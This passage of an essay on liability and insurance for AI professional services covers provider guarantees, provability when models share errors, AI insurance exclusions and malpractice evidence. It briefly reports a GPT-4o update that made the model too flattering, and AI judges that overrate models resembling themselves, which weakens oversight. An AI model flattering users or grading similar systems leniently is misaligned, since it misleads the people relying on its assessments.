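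A regulated firm can instead build its service on someone else's model, as Garfield does. This is quicker, and the client gets established rules on insurance, complaints and discipline. The firm cannot fix the model, though it can add checks, refuse difficult cases or change supplier. It also usually can't recover the full cost of an error from the developer, because developers tend to cap their liability to business customers as well.

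The firm is still a better-informed customer than its clients. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten law firms use the same model, and an improvement that costs the developer $1 million would save each firm $300,000 a year in payouts. No single firm would pay for the improvement, but the developer can profit by making it and charging each firm $200,000 more, if the firms can tell that the model has improved. A firm that pays for its mistakes keeps count of them, so it can compare two versions of a model, which a tenant with one lease cannot do.

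In the last arrangement, an insurer backs a software vendor directly, with no professional firm involved. This is the easiest arrangement to set up, and it may be the only one a small vendor can afford. But the vendor pays a premium instead of the losses, so its promise to cover losses is evidence of quality only if the premium depends on how often the system fails.

In the two-provider example, errors cost $300 per review for the better provider and $1,500 for the worse one. An insurer that cannot tell them apart would charge both the average, $900. The worse provider would accept, since its errors cost more than that. The better provider would be paying three times what its errors cost, and might prefer to carry the risk itself or offer no guarantee. If it leaves, the insurer covers only the worse provider and must raise the premium to $1,500. To avoid this, the insurer has to test each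 system before covering it and again whenever the vendor changes the model.

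## Limits on a provider's promise: proof, capital and shared errors

A client may get nothing even from a provider that tests its system and sincerely promises to pay for mistakes. The client may be unable to prove that the work was wrong, the provider may not have the money, or a court may refuse to enforce the promised payment.

Provability is the chance that a client can prove a failure well enough to be compensated. A client who sues for negligence has to show that the provider was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas reports that Anat Lior, a law professor who also advises an insurer, argues that AI makes both harder to show. Models fail in ways that are difficult to foresee, and several companies may have contributed to a failure. A provider can make the client's task easier by contract. If it promises to pay for every clause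 it misses, the client does not have to prove carelessness, but still has to show that a competent reviewer would have reported the clause and that knowing about it would have prevented the loss.

### Providers with too little to lose

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed the judgment-proof problem, which arises when a company has too few assets to pay the damages a court could order. Its victims go partly unpaid, and Shavell showed that the company also takes too little care, because it ignores any harm that exceeds the value of its assets.

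A start-up with $750,000 in assets might review a lease on which the client could lose $5 million. If its system misses the dangerous clause 1% of the time, and a $10,000 second check would cut that to 0.5%, the check would save the client $25,000 on average. But the start-up cannot lose more than $750,000, so the check would save it only $3,750 on average, and it would skip it. Even if the start-up had to pay for every error, it would need at least $2 million in assets for the check to be worth its cost.

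A rule that makes providers liable only for carelessness works somewhat better. If a court would call skipping the check careless, a provider that makes the check owes nothing when an error slips through. Skipping it then costs the start-up $7,500 on average, which is still less than the $10,000 price of the check, so the start-up would skip it, but any provider with more than $1 million would make the check. The rule works only if clients can prove that a provider skipped the check.

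Insurance for the full $5 million would protect the client, but the start-up has little reason to buy it. A fair premium for the job is $50,000, while the start-up's own expected loss is $7,500. Most of the premium would cover harm that now falls on the client. Unless clients ask for proof of insurance and pay more for insured work, a regulator has to make insurance compulsory, as it is for English law firms.

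The largest model developers have far more money than any start-up, but they mostly disclaim liability. Small companies are more willing to promise compensation, partly because they have less to lose if the promise proves expensive.

### What courts will enforce

If clients can prove only half of the failures, a client who loses $50,000 needs a promise of $100,000 to be fully compensated on average. Courts distrust such clauses because a sum well above the loss looks like a punishment, and many legal systems limit contractual penalties. Bauer estimates the largest multiple of the loss that courts in four countries would enforce.

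| Country | Rule | Multiple of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The sum must be reasonable given the loss | About 1 |
| Austria | Judges can reduce an excessive sum, even between businesses | 1.5 |
| England | The sum must not be out of all proportion to a legitimate interest | 3, with a range of 1.2 to 4 |
| Germany | Courts generally cannot reduce a penalty that two businesses negotiated | 10, with a range of 3 to 25 |

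The German figure would not help most buyers of AI services, because they accept standard terms, for which Bauer puts the multiple near 1. In England, a provider may be able to avoid the penalty rule, which applies only to sums that fall due when someone breaks a contract. A fixed payment for a missed clause might not count as a penalty if it is sold as part of the service.

### How much a provider must promise

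Bauer combines proof, capital and law into one condition, starting with who or what determines whether the work was wrong. Some errors are random slips that another AI system would catch. Others are common errors, which one model makes in many cases or several models share. A checker that runs on the provider's model will tend to miss the common errors too.

Consider 100 failures, of which 60 are common errors. The checker shares the provider's blind spot in 40% of those 60, so it misses 24 and can recognize the other 76. Clients lose some of these cases for ordinary reasons, such as missing documents. If they succeed in 85% of the 76, about 65 of the 100 clients receive compensation. Bauer writes this as a formula:

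Provability = θ₀ × (1 − ξκ) = 0.85 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.646

Here θ₀ is the chance of proving a failure with an independent checker, κ is the fraction of errors that are shared, and ξ is how far the checker shares the provider's model.

For clients to recover their losses on average, the promised sum must be at least the loss divided by provability. On a $500,000 legal matter, that minimum is $774,000, compared with $588,000 if the checker is independent. The provider's error rate doesn't affect the minimum, because a higher rate raises losses and payouts in the same proportion.

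A provider with $5 million of insurance can make that promise credibly, but one that relies on $750,000 of its own capital cannot. A court would also have to enforce payment of 1.55 times the loss. On Bauer's figures, English courts and German courts dealing with negotiated contracts would enforce that multiple, Austrian courts would stop just short of it, and American courts would refuse. If payment is limited to the loss itself, clients in the United States cannot be fully compensated on average unless they can prove every failure.

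The law therefore limits promises on small matters, and capital limits them on large ones. In England, capital becomes the tighter limit at about $1.7 million for a provider with $5 million, and at $250,000 for a provider with $750,000.

Bauer expects provability to fall as AI improves, because better models stop making random slips first, so a growing proportion of the remaining errors are shared with the checker. If all errors were shared, provability in the example would be 0.51 and the promise would have to be $980,000. Better evidence-gathering would not solve this, since a checker with the same blind spot misses the error however good its records are. Bauer therefore recommends requiring the checking system to use a model from a different company, trained on different data.

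Falling provability does not necessarily make clients worse off. If the provider promises to repay only the actual loss, a client facing a 1% error rate and a provability of 0.646 expects to bear $1,770 of uncompensated loss. That falls to $245 if the error rate drops to 0.1%, even if provability also drops to 0.51. Although the promise becomes a weaker signal of quality, the client needs it less.

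### Weak points in the calculation

Bauer chose these values to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from court cases. Providers rarely disclose which models they use, so nobody can observe ξ directly. As a rough guide, Bauer notes that the three largest model developers receive about 40%, 27% and 21% of what businesses spend on language models, so two companies choosing independently in those proportions would share a developer about 28% of the time. Bauer's compliance firm could benefit if clients came to want independent checks.

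The main objection is that courts hear human experts. Once the landlord has used a clause, a lawyer who reads the lease knows where to look, so a blind spot in the provider's model no longer matters much. With a human expert, ξ is close to zero, and the promise need only be $588,000, which the uninsured provider could pay. Hiring an expert makes sense for a $500,000 claim but not for a $300 one, so Bauer's problem seems more serious for small claims. Experts may also rely on AI.

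Clients also try harder to prove their case when more money is at stake. In a follow-up simulation, Bauer found that accounting for this extra effort lowered the required promise by about a fifth. If the same reduction held here, the required promise would fall from $774,000 to roughly $620,000.

Full compensation is a demanding standard, and a promise that doesn't meet Bauer's condition for it may still be worth paying for. In the earlier contract example, a client did much better with a provider that covered only 60% of the loss.

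The argument does not apply to mechanical checks, such as reconciling an account or testing a formal proof, because they do not share a language model's blind spots. The arithmetic in a tax return can be checked this way, but the advice about which deductions to claim cannot.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

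Models may make the same mistakes for reasons other than shared blind spots. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, including people, and a mistake in the answer key makes good models look wrong on the same question. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's make far fewer errors.

Bauer uses 60% as the share of errors that two models have in common, which is probably too high. The figure is how often the models gave the same answer when both were wrong, so it leaves out questions that only one got wrong. Suppose one model gets 100 questions wrong and a second model gets half of these right. The two then share a wrong answer on 30 questions. With κ at 0.3, the promise on the $500,000 matter falls to $668,000. For a missed clause, where there is only one way to be wrong, the models would share all 50 errors and the promise would have to be $735,000. The provider with $750,000 could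 afford either promise.

Shared errors also affect AI systems that grade other systems. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested nine judges on 39 models and found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Bauer reports an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Using a different model as the judge is therefore not enough to avoid this bias. This is another reason for regulators and insurers to test AI services on cases with known answers.

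A client who asks several AI services for an opinion may also get advice that is less independent than it seems. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview anywhere, although some may have been unsuitable. Gorecki and Hardt, whose study of 50 models Bauer cites, found, however, that models rarely all reject the same person. A second model is a useful check, but its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent expert's.

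### Why common errors worry insurers

An insurer can easily handle many unrelated mistakes. The two columns below describe a hypothetical insurer that covers a million AI-delivered cases a year and loses $10,000 on each one that fails. Both columns have the same average cost.

| | Unrelated slips | One common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 0.1% in each case | 10% a year that 1% of all cases fail |
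| Average cost per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Usual year | $9.4 million to $10.6 million | Nothing |
| Bad year | Above $11 million about once in a thousand years | $100 million one year in ten |

If the slips are unrelated, the insurer can charge slightly more than $10 million and keep a small reserve. To survive the common fault, it needs $100 million available every year. Premiums supply part of that, and if investors want a 10% return for risking the rest, the premium rises to about $18 million.

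As a provider gains customers, its losses from unrelated errors become more predictable, but if those customers use the same model, the loss from a shared error grows. A provider that carries this risk itself becomes unable to pay court judgments when clients most need it to. With $20 million, it could pay all its claims in nine years out of ten, but only 20 cents on the dollar in the other year.

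A loss of $100 million would not threaten a large insurer, which also covers ships, houses and hurricanes. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think private insurers could bear AI catastrophes costing tens of billions of dollars. But nobody knows how likely a shared fault is or how many policies it would affect. Three companies supply over 80% of the models that businesses use. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a hurricane has an outside cause and a measurable strength, whereas a fault in a new version of a model has neither and can reach every customer at once.

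Trout and colleagues give some reasons for calm: developers offer several families of models that fail in different ways, most companies that build on these models keep a backup from another supplier, and developers repair faults quickly. In 2025, for example, OpenAI took about a week to withdraw an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. These defences work best against failures that somebody notices. A company switches to its backup when a model stops responding, but not when the model misses a type of clause without anyone noticing. Repairing the model later does not correct the leases that clients have already signed.

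The wording of an insurance policy can matter as much as its payout limit. Many policies treat related errors as one claim. If a policy pays up to $1 million per claim and a court decides that 10,000 failures with one cause are a single claim, the payout averages at most $100 per failure. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers specify in advance which AI errors count as one claim, because courts have struggled with such questions. After the attack on the World Trade Center, billions of dollars depended on whether the two plane strikes counted as one event or two.

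### Insurance that excludes AI

Some insurers have responded by refusing to cover AI. Since January 2026, standard forms from the Insurance Services Office, which writes policy wording for American insurers, have let any insurer exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies, which pay when a business injures people or damages their property. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. Bauer also names Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway among the insurers that have filed to use the standard forms or their own. State regulators have approved over 80% of these exclusions, according to Trout and colleagues.

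An approved form has no effect until an insurer adds it to a policy. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August, a small number for a country with millions of businesses. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. Businesses with such policies may be covered, but will find out only when they claim. Thomas Bentz, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, told Andrews (*How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*) that the industry was still working out whether an injury caused by AI belongs under general liability or cyber insurance.

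Bauer calculated how the exclusions might affect professional promises for six kinds of work in four countries. If the checker shares the provider's model as much as in the earlier example, full compensation is possible in 12 of the 24 combinations when insurance pays. When it does not, full compensation is possible in 4 combinations if uninsured providers have 15% as much money as insured ones, and in 10 if they have 25%.

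This probably overstates the effect so far, because the standard forms apply to general liability, while claims over bad professional advice normally fall under professional liability insurance. Berkley's exclusion matters more to professionals because it also covers errors and omissions. Leung and colleagues classify 39 of the 55 AI threats they studied as excluded under it, compared with 3 under the standard form on a narrow reading. They also list exclusions aimed at architects and engineers. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November exclusions were spreading through errors and omissions policies more generally.

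Broadly worded AI exclusions in insurance policies could also hurt a human professional who signs for an AI system's work. Gray and Mills, of the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, give a sample clause that excludes claims "arising out of the use of artificial intelligence". With that wording, a lawyer who searched a lease with an AI tool, read it personally and still missed a lease term might have no cover, even though the mistake was the lawyer's own. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by selling cover, but the sample clause supports his concern.

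### The new AI policies

A few insurers have started to sell the cover that others are withdrawing. Munich Re has backed AI vendors' performance guarantees since 2018. Armilla introduced a liability policy for AI errors in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which appeared in July 2025, offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit. Testudo began insuring mid-sized businesses in January 2026, and a Munich Re subsidiary followed with a policy for small ones in March.

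These limits are more than enough for one $500,000 legal matter, but the largest covers only half of the $100 million fault in the example. Several of the policies come from insurers outside the normal state approval system, which gives buyers less protection if the insurer fails.

Nobody can yet say how reliably the policies pay claims. Leung and colleagues classified them from public descriptions, not signed contracts, and none of the insurers had published claims data. The cover also matches known problems poorly. Seven products covered gradual decline in a model's accuracy, for which a companion study found no recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

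The main gap is the model itself. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, including its invented facts. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so this advice comes from inside the market. The exclusion would protect insurers from shared errors by leaving the losses with start-ups that build on other companies' models and cannot repair them. The insurer and the start-up would also have to establish whether a missed clause was caused by the model or by poor instructions.

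Other arrangements could cover shared errors. Companies in one profession could form a mutual insurer and buy protection against extreme years, or investors could buy bonds that lose their value after a major AI failure. Leung and colleagues explain that such bonds don't exist because no one has agreed on which events would trigger the loss. They consider a government guarantee the last and least likely step.

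### Pricing cover from activity logs

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but AI systems change too quickly to build up a useful record. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose using the log of an AI agent's actions instead. Their method scores each action for how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it happens and how clearly it can be attributed to the agent. It then combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the expected claim.

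In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, a single price for the product differed from the expected claim by $17,700 on average, while a price based on the log differed by $569. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged financial firms by up to $55,000. Low-risk customers would leave, like the better provider in the earlier insurance example.

The test favours the method, because rules like those that set the prices also generated the losses. Experts who reviewed 300 of the loss estimates accepted 295, which suggests that the rules are sensible but not that the dollar amounts are right. Accurate prices did not reduce the worst losses, which fell only when the log triggered a review before a risky action. On 1,000 real logs from coding agents, these reviews covered 18.8% of tasks and cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%.

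Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined job and restricted permissions, since an insurer can't compare the logs of an agent that might do anything. They also accept that shared failures would need caps on cover, reinsurance or public money.

The method has a more basic weakness when applied to professional advice, because it assumes that an action that only reads data cannot cause a loss. This makes sense for a coding agent, whose expensive mistakes are actions such as deleting a database. But a contract reviewer mostly reads, and its expensive mistakes are omissions. The log may show that the system opened every page of the lease without showing that it overlooked a clause.

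Trout and colleagues also suggest basing prices on realistic tests, which suits this kind of work better. If expected payouts are $300 per review, as for the better service in the earlier example, and the insurer keeps 10% of the premium, the premium is $333. The insurer then has to add a charge for shared errors. In the million-case example, this charge was about $8 million on expected claims of $10 million, but it depended on an assumed 10% yearly chance of a fault, and no insurer has the data to estimate that chance.

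## Whether liability makes AI providers build safer systems

Liability can compensate clients after something has gone wrong, but Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that ordinary insurance compensates victims much more cheaply than lawsuits do, because the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that a victim receives. The main justification for liability therefore has to be that it prevents accidents, which for AI providers means that it leads them to build safer systems.

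1. A provider that pays for errors will spend money on preventing them.
2. It controls the system, so the spending works.
3. It learns from every claim.
4. So liability makes AI systems safer.

### How much prevention pays for itself

In the contract example, the AI service misses a bad clause in 1% of contracts, and each miss costs the client $50,000. Suppose each extra check costs $50 and halves the error rate.

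| Extra checks | Cost of checks | Error rate | Client's expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 1% | $500 | $500 |
| 1 | $50 | 0.5% | $250 | $300 |
| 2 | $100 | 0.25% | $125 | $225 |
| 3 | $150 | 0.125% | $62.50 | $212.50 |
| 4 | $200 | 0.0625% | $31.25 | $231.25 |

Three checks give the lowest total, because a fourth would cost $50 and prevent only $31.25 of losses. Shavell defines optimal care in the same way, as the level that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm.

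A provider that pays for all its clients' losses bears these totals itself, so it makes three checks. A provider that pays 60% of the losses makes two, one that pays 30% makes one, and one that pays less than 20% makes none. Partial liability can therefore be useful, because a single check removes half of the errors. But it is optimistic to assume that every check halves the errors, since each has to catch errors that the earlier ones missed, and a checker running on the same model often would not.

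A rule that makes providers pay only for carelessness can also lead them to run three checks, if courts treat anything less as careless. But courts can apply such a standard only to conduct they can judge, and Shavell mentions research and development as hard to include. A court can find out whether a provider ran its checks, but it can hardly judge whether the provider should have trained a better model two years earlier. Digital Diagnostics and Doctronic accept malpractice liability, which is liability for carelessness, so they have less reason to do research than if they had promised to pay for every error.

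### When regulation does better

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) bases the choice between liability and regulation on four things: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether victims will sue, and how much each system costs to run.

AI providers usually know more about their systems than a regulator does, which favours liability. But liability depends on victims noticing that someone has harmed them, and buyers of credence goods often don't. Many clients also could not prove their losses, and many small providers could not pay for a large one. Lawsuits cost money only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to pay for inspections whether or not it does. This advantage of liability is smaller with AI, because a regulator can run one set of test cases on a system that serves every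 client.

Shavell concluded that liability should be the main control on ordinary accidents, and that regulators should directly restrict activities with serious hazards to health or the environment. By that standard, liability may be enough for lease reviews, but autonomous diagnosis also needs a regulator. Shavell later found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) that using both is generally best. Regulators know too little about the risk, and companies that may escape a lawsuit take too little care, so each method partly offsets the other's weakness.

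### Whether the professional or the developer should pay

Professionals often use systems that other companies built, and the law could make either the professional or the builder liable. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares the two rules in a model first circulated in November 2025.

An expert chooses between a safe course, such as settling a lawsuit, and a risky one, such as going to trial. The risky course earns the expert 4, but three times in ten it harms the client by 20, and the expert then also loses 4 in reputation and regret. An AI system recommends one of the two courses. If the system is reliable in that case, the recommendation is right, and if it hallucinates, the recommendation is right half the time. A system that is reliable 40% of the time is therefore right 70% of the time. The expert can pay 0.2 to check a recommendation,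 which exposes 80% of hallucinations. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable, but the expert cannot see whether it has done so.

These numbers come from one of the paper's graphs, and the results below follow from its formulas. The joint gain is what the expert and the developer earn together after paying for all harm.

| Reliability before the developer invests | If the expert is liable | If the developer is liable |
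|---|---|---|
| 40% | Expert checks, reliability stays at 40%, joint gain 0.81 | Nobody checks, reliability rises to 55%, joint gain 0.60 |
| 80% | Expert checks, reliability stays at 80%, joint gain 2.04 | Nobody checks, reliability rises to 89%, joint gain 2.19 |
| 90% | Nobody checks, reliability stays at 90%, joint gain 2.36 | Nobody checks, reliability rises to 98%, joint gain 2.60 |

A liable expert checks the system's recommendation when checking is worthwhile. The developer then has no reason to improve the system, because the expert can't see the improvement and won't pay more for it. A liable developer does improve the system, but the expert follows the system's advice without checking because the developer pays for any harm. Making the expert liable is better only when the resulting checks are worth more than the investment the developer would otherwise have made. With these numbers,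 expert liability stops being better once the technology is about 65% reliable before the developer spends anything.

The best rule therefore changes as AI improves. Invented facts have become rare in the best systems, which favours making the developer liable for them. Omissions are still common in difficult legal research, so a lawyer's check may be more useful there.

De Chiara and colleagues also find that an expert who is better at checking can make the system worse, because a liable developer that expects the expert to catch most errors has less reason to prevent them. A compromise would make the developer liable only if the expert had checked, but experts would then check some recommendations just to shift the liability, and they would have to prove in court that they had checked.

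This model's results depend on the expert being unable to see how accurate the system is. If accuracy were public, a liable expert would pay more for a better system, and the developer would invest the right amount even without being liable. Published test results for each new version could therefore partly replace developer liability.

The model also assumes that both parties can pay. Arlen and MacLeod dropped that assumption in *Torts, Expertise, and Authority*, a 2005 study of American managed care organizations, health insurers that review doctors' treatment plans and can refuse to pay for them. Patients could usually sue only the doctor, because most doctors were independent contractors and federal law generally shielded the insurers. Arlen and MacLeod found that making the organization liable for its doctors' mistakes works as well as making the doctors liable if the doctors can pay,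 and better if they can't. They also wanted the organization to be liable for its own careless refusals to pay.

An AI provider that hires a doctor to sign its output has even more control than those insurers had, since it chooses the model and decides how many cases the doctor sees. In Arlen and MacLeod's model, doctors mostly err by accident, and the expertise they acquired before seeing the patient prevents errors. Similar reasoning applies to an AI system, which learns most of what it knows before it sees a case. Since even careful doctors make mistakes, damages above the right level distort their behaviour in the model, and the same should be true of AI providers.

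### What malpractice liability has done to medical care

Few AI providers have been liable for long, so most of the evidence on whether liability makes expert work safer comes from medicine, and the findings conflict.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied the US Military Health System. Active-duty personnel can't sue over treatment at a military hospital, but their families can, and everyone can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber compared active-duty patients treated on and off base, using patients who could sue in both places to account for other differences between the hospitals. They also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients switched to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

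NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) summarizes a study of military medicine that used the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less hospital care and 22% less diagnostic testing, with no evidence of more deaths or readmissions. So liability led to more testing without visibly improving health. The effect may differ elsewhere because military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary and active-duty patients are healthier than average.

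Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found evidence that liability protects patients. They compared hospitals in Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Texas and South Carolina, which capped compensation for things like pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005, with hospitals in 26 states that introduced no caps. Nora Freeman Engstrom's 2015 review of their working paper in the online law journal Jotwell puts the increase in reported preventable injuries at 10% to 15%. Care got worse gradually, and the mistakes were usually not fatal. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), a note on the published version by the US health agency AHRQ, also reports more preventable harm after caps. The injury counts come from billing records, which miss many injuries, and Zabinski and Black concede that some other change in those states could have caused the increase.

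Most other studies have results closer to Frakes and Gruber's. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Fifteen of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics found no link with liability, nor did any of the seven on readmissions and avoidable admissions. Five of the 12 that used other measures, such as patient safety indicators, found a link in some analyses. An editorial in the same journal, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), warned that the review may be biased towards finding no link, because it combined subtle legal changes, which doctors often don't understand, with measures such as claims and premiums.

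Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) assessed more than 100 findings in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* and concluded that caps on compensation reduce the use of care without clearly harming patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members would gain from caps, paid for the work, but the paper's conclusion on harm matches that of the earlier review.

Frakes and Gruber measured deaths and readmissions, and Zabinski and Black also found no clear rise in deaths, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Liability may prevent some lesser mistakes without changing how many patients die. It may also matter most where care is poor. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite a study by Frakes and Jena in which stricter malpractice standards reduced complications in areas with low-quality care and had no detectable effect elsewhere.

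Malpractice liability also puts little financial pressure on doctors. Engstrom reports that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, that one in six valid claims brings no payment, and that an individual doctor's insurance premium usually does not depend on past claims. In the contract example, a provider with so little money at stake would make no checks. Much of the pressure on doctors must therefore come from the stress, lost time and damaged reputation that a lawsuit brings. With an AI provider, the pressure would fall on the company and its managers. Their incentive could be weaker than a doctor's, or stronger if the company pays for its errors.

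Utah's bill would let a patient collect the full sum from any company that controls the system. Such joint liability protects the patient's compensation, but it may weaken the incentive for the party that made the mistake. Several American states have limited joint liability so that each defendant pays closer to its own share. In the obstetric studies that Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed, six results showed better outcomes after these limits, three showed no effect and none showed worse outcomes. A plausible reason is that careless doctors could no longer count on the hospital to pay.

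### What anaesthetists learned from claims

Anaesthesia is the usual example of a profession that became safer under pressure from lawsuits. In the early 1980s, anaesthetists were about 3% of insured American doctors but accounted for 11% of the money that insurers paid for injuries. Their professional society began collecting the files of closed claims to find the main causes of loss and suggest ways to prevent injuries, expecting that premiums would then fall (Posner 2001, *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution*).

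Among 6,894 anaesthesia claims, the odds that a case involved death or permanent brain damage did fall by about 5% a year between 1975 and 2000. The profession recommended monitors for blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide in 1986, but the trend did not seem to change when doctors started using them. OpenAnesthesia, a teaching site, suggests better training and safer drugs as other possible causes, and considers whether lawyers brought different kinds of cases. The improvement has continued, with claims per 100 anaesthetists falling from 4.9 to 3.2 between 2010 and 2019, the largest drop in any specialty, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Anesthesiology Continues to Improve Patient Safety* (2021).

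Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the improvement liability caused, but they do show that a profession can learn from claims by pooling them. A single anaesthetist might see one disaster in a career, and would learn little from it about which precautions work. AI providers would have to share their claims to get the same benefit, and may be reluctant to share them with competitors.

### Liability and new products

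Liability can also make companies stop selling. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its product failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes how suppliers of polymers and silicone withdrew from the whole implant market, which was a small part of their business. Patenting of other implants fell 36% relative to other medical devices. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that did not design or make the implants, and patenting recovered four to five years later.

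Model developers are in much the same position as DuPont. They sell one product to many industries, and a start-up's diagnostic service adds little to their revenue. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen, because harm is hard to predict and many companies that build on the common input are small enough to go bankrupt. OpenAI already forbids customers to offer tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional. De Chiara and colleagues would put more liability on developers as models improve, but in their analysis, the developer stops offering the system if the possible harm is large enough.

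Suing the company that makes the finished product seems to have a milder effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 medical device companies from 1995 to 2020, through 37 mass lawsuits. While the suits lasted, typically about seven years, the defendants introduced about 40% fewer new products in the affected categories. Introductions picked up again soon after the suits ended, and the new products had fewer and less severe reported problems than the earlier ones.

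This evidence is closer to the case of AI than the studies of doctors are, because a device company can redesign its product for all its customers. But lawsuits tend to follow the worst products, and the next product would probably have been better anyway, so the evidence is not conclusive. However, Galasso and Luo also found that the companies appeared to put more resources into safety technology.

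### What a liable AI provider would fix, and what it would avoid

AI strengthens the argument for liability because a provider can correct every copy of its system at once. Suppose a $1 million improvement cuts the rate of missed clauses from 1% to 0.95%, saving clients an average of $25 per contract. A lawyer with 100 contracts a year would prevent only $2,500 of losses and would not pay for it. A provider with 100,000 contracts a year would prevent $2.5 million of losses. If it covers 60% of those losses, the improvement saves it $1.5 million a year in payouts, which is more than the improvement costs, so it makes the improvement.

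The provider has more reason to fix errors that clients can prove, though. Suppose two faults each cost clients $1 million a year, and each would cost $100,000 to fix. One makes the system miss clauses that landlords later use, and 60% of the affected clients get compensation. The other makes it overlook chances to negotiate a lower rent, and only 2% of the affected clients ever notice and prove it. Fixing the first fault saves the provider $600,000 and fixing the second saves $20,000, so the provider fixes only the first, although both do the same damage.

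Learning from claims has a similar problem. A system that reviews 100,000 contracts a year and misses a clause in 1% of them makes 1,000 errors. If 2% of the affected clients claim, as in medicine, the provider hears of 20 cases. It could then search its old reviews for the same fault, which no human lawyer could do on that scale. But the search might identify the other 980 clients, each with a claim to $30,000, and create $29.4 million of new liability. The provider has a strong financial reason not to search, since it can fix the fault for future clients without doing so.

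Such a provider would also prefer to keep few records. Engstrom notes that many experts think malpractice liability leads people to hide medical mistakes. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over medical devices depended significantly on whether reports of problems were public. For twenty years, the US Food and Drug Administration had kept some of those reports in a database closed to the public. Liability would therefore work better if providers also had a duty to keep logs and tell affected clients about known faults. Limiting what a provider owes for faults it reports itself might also help, though some clients would receive less compensation.

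A liable provider may also avoid hard cases. If it charges $600 per contract and pays $30,000 for each missed clause, it loses money on any contract where it expects to err more than about 2% of the time. It will refuse complicated leases unless it can charge more for them. Refusal helps clients who then go to a better lawyer but harms those who sign without advice. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite several surveys in which doctors report avoiding risky procedures for fear of lawsuits.

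Refusals can both prevent and cause deaths. *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability* examined surgery for broken upper arms. In states with less liability pressure, a one-percentage-point increase in the surgery rate was associated with increases of 0.32 points in the rate of successful treatment and 0.21 points in the death rate. Surgeons there may have been operating on riskier patients. The study could not establish that liability caused the differences.

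A provider can also pass hard cases to a human, and whether it does so too often or too rarely depends on who pays for the review. In the earlier example, a lawyer's half-hour review cost $150 and caught 60% of the missed clauses. If the provider pays for the review and covers $30,000 per missed clause, it sends a contract to the lawyer when the chance of an error is above 0.83%. The best threshold for the client and provider together is 0.5%, so the provider sends too few contracts. If the client or a health insurer pays, the provider has an incentive to send every case, much as doctors whose patients can sue order more tests. A fixed price that includes any human review removes that incentive.

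### Harm to people who are not clients

A client can claim only for the client's own loss. If a landlord's AI service drafts an unlawful clause and tenants obey it because they don't know better, the landlord has no reason to sue. An AI doctor that prescribes antibiotics too readily may please its patients while making the drugs less effective for everyone else. Competition doesn't protect tenants or future patients either. Shavell notes that customers will pay less for a product they know is risky, but these people aren't the customers. They need a regulator or a claim of their own, like the one Nippon is seeking against OpenAI.

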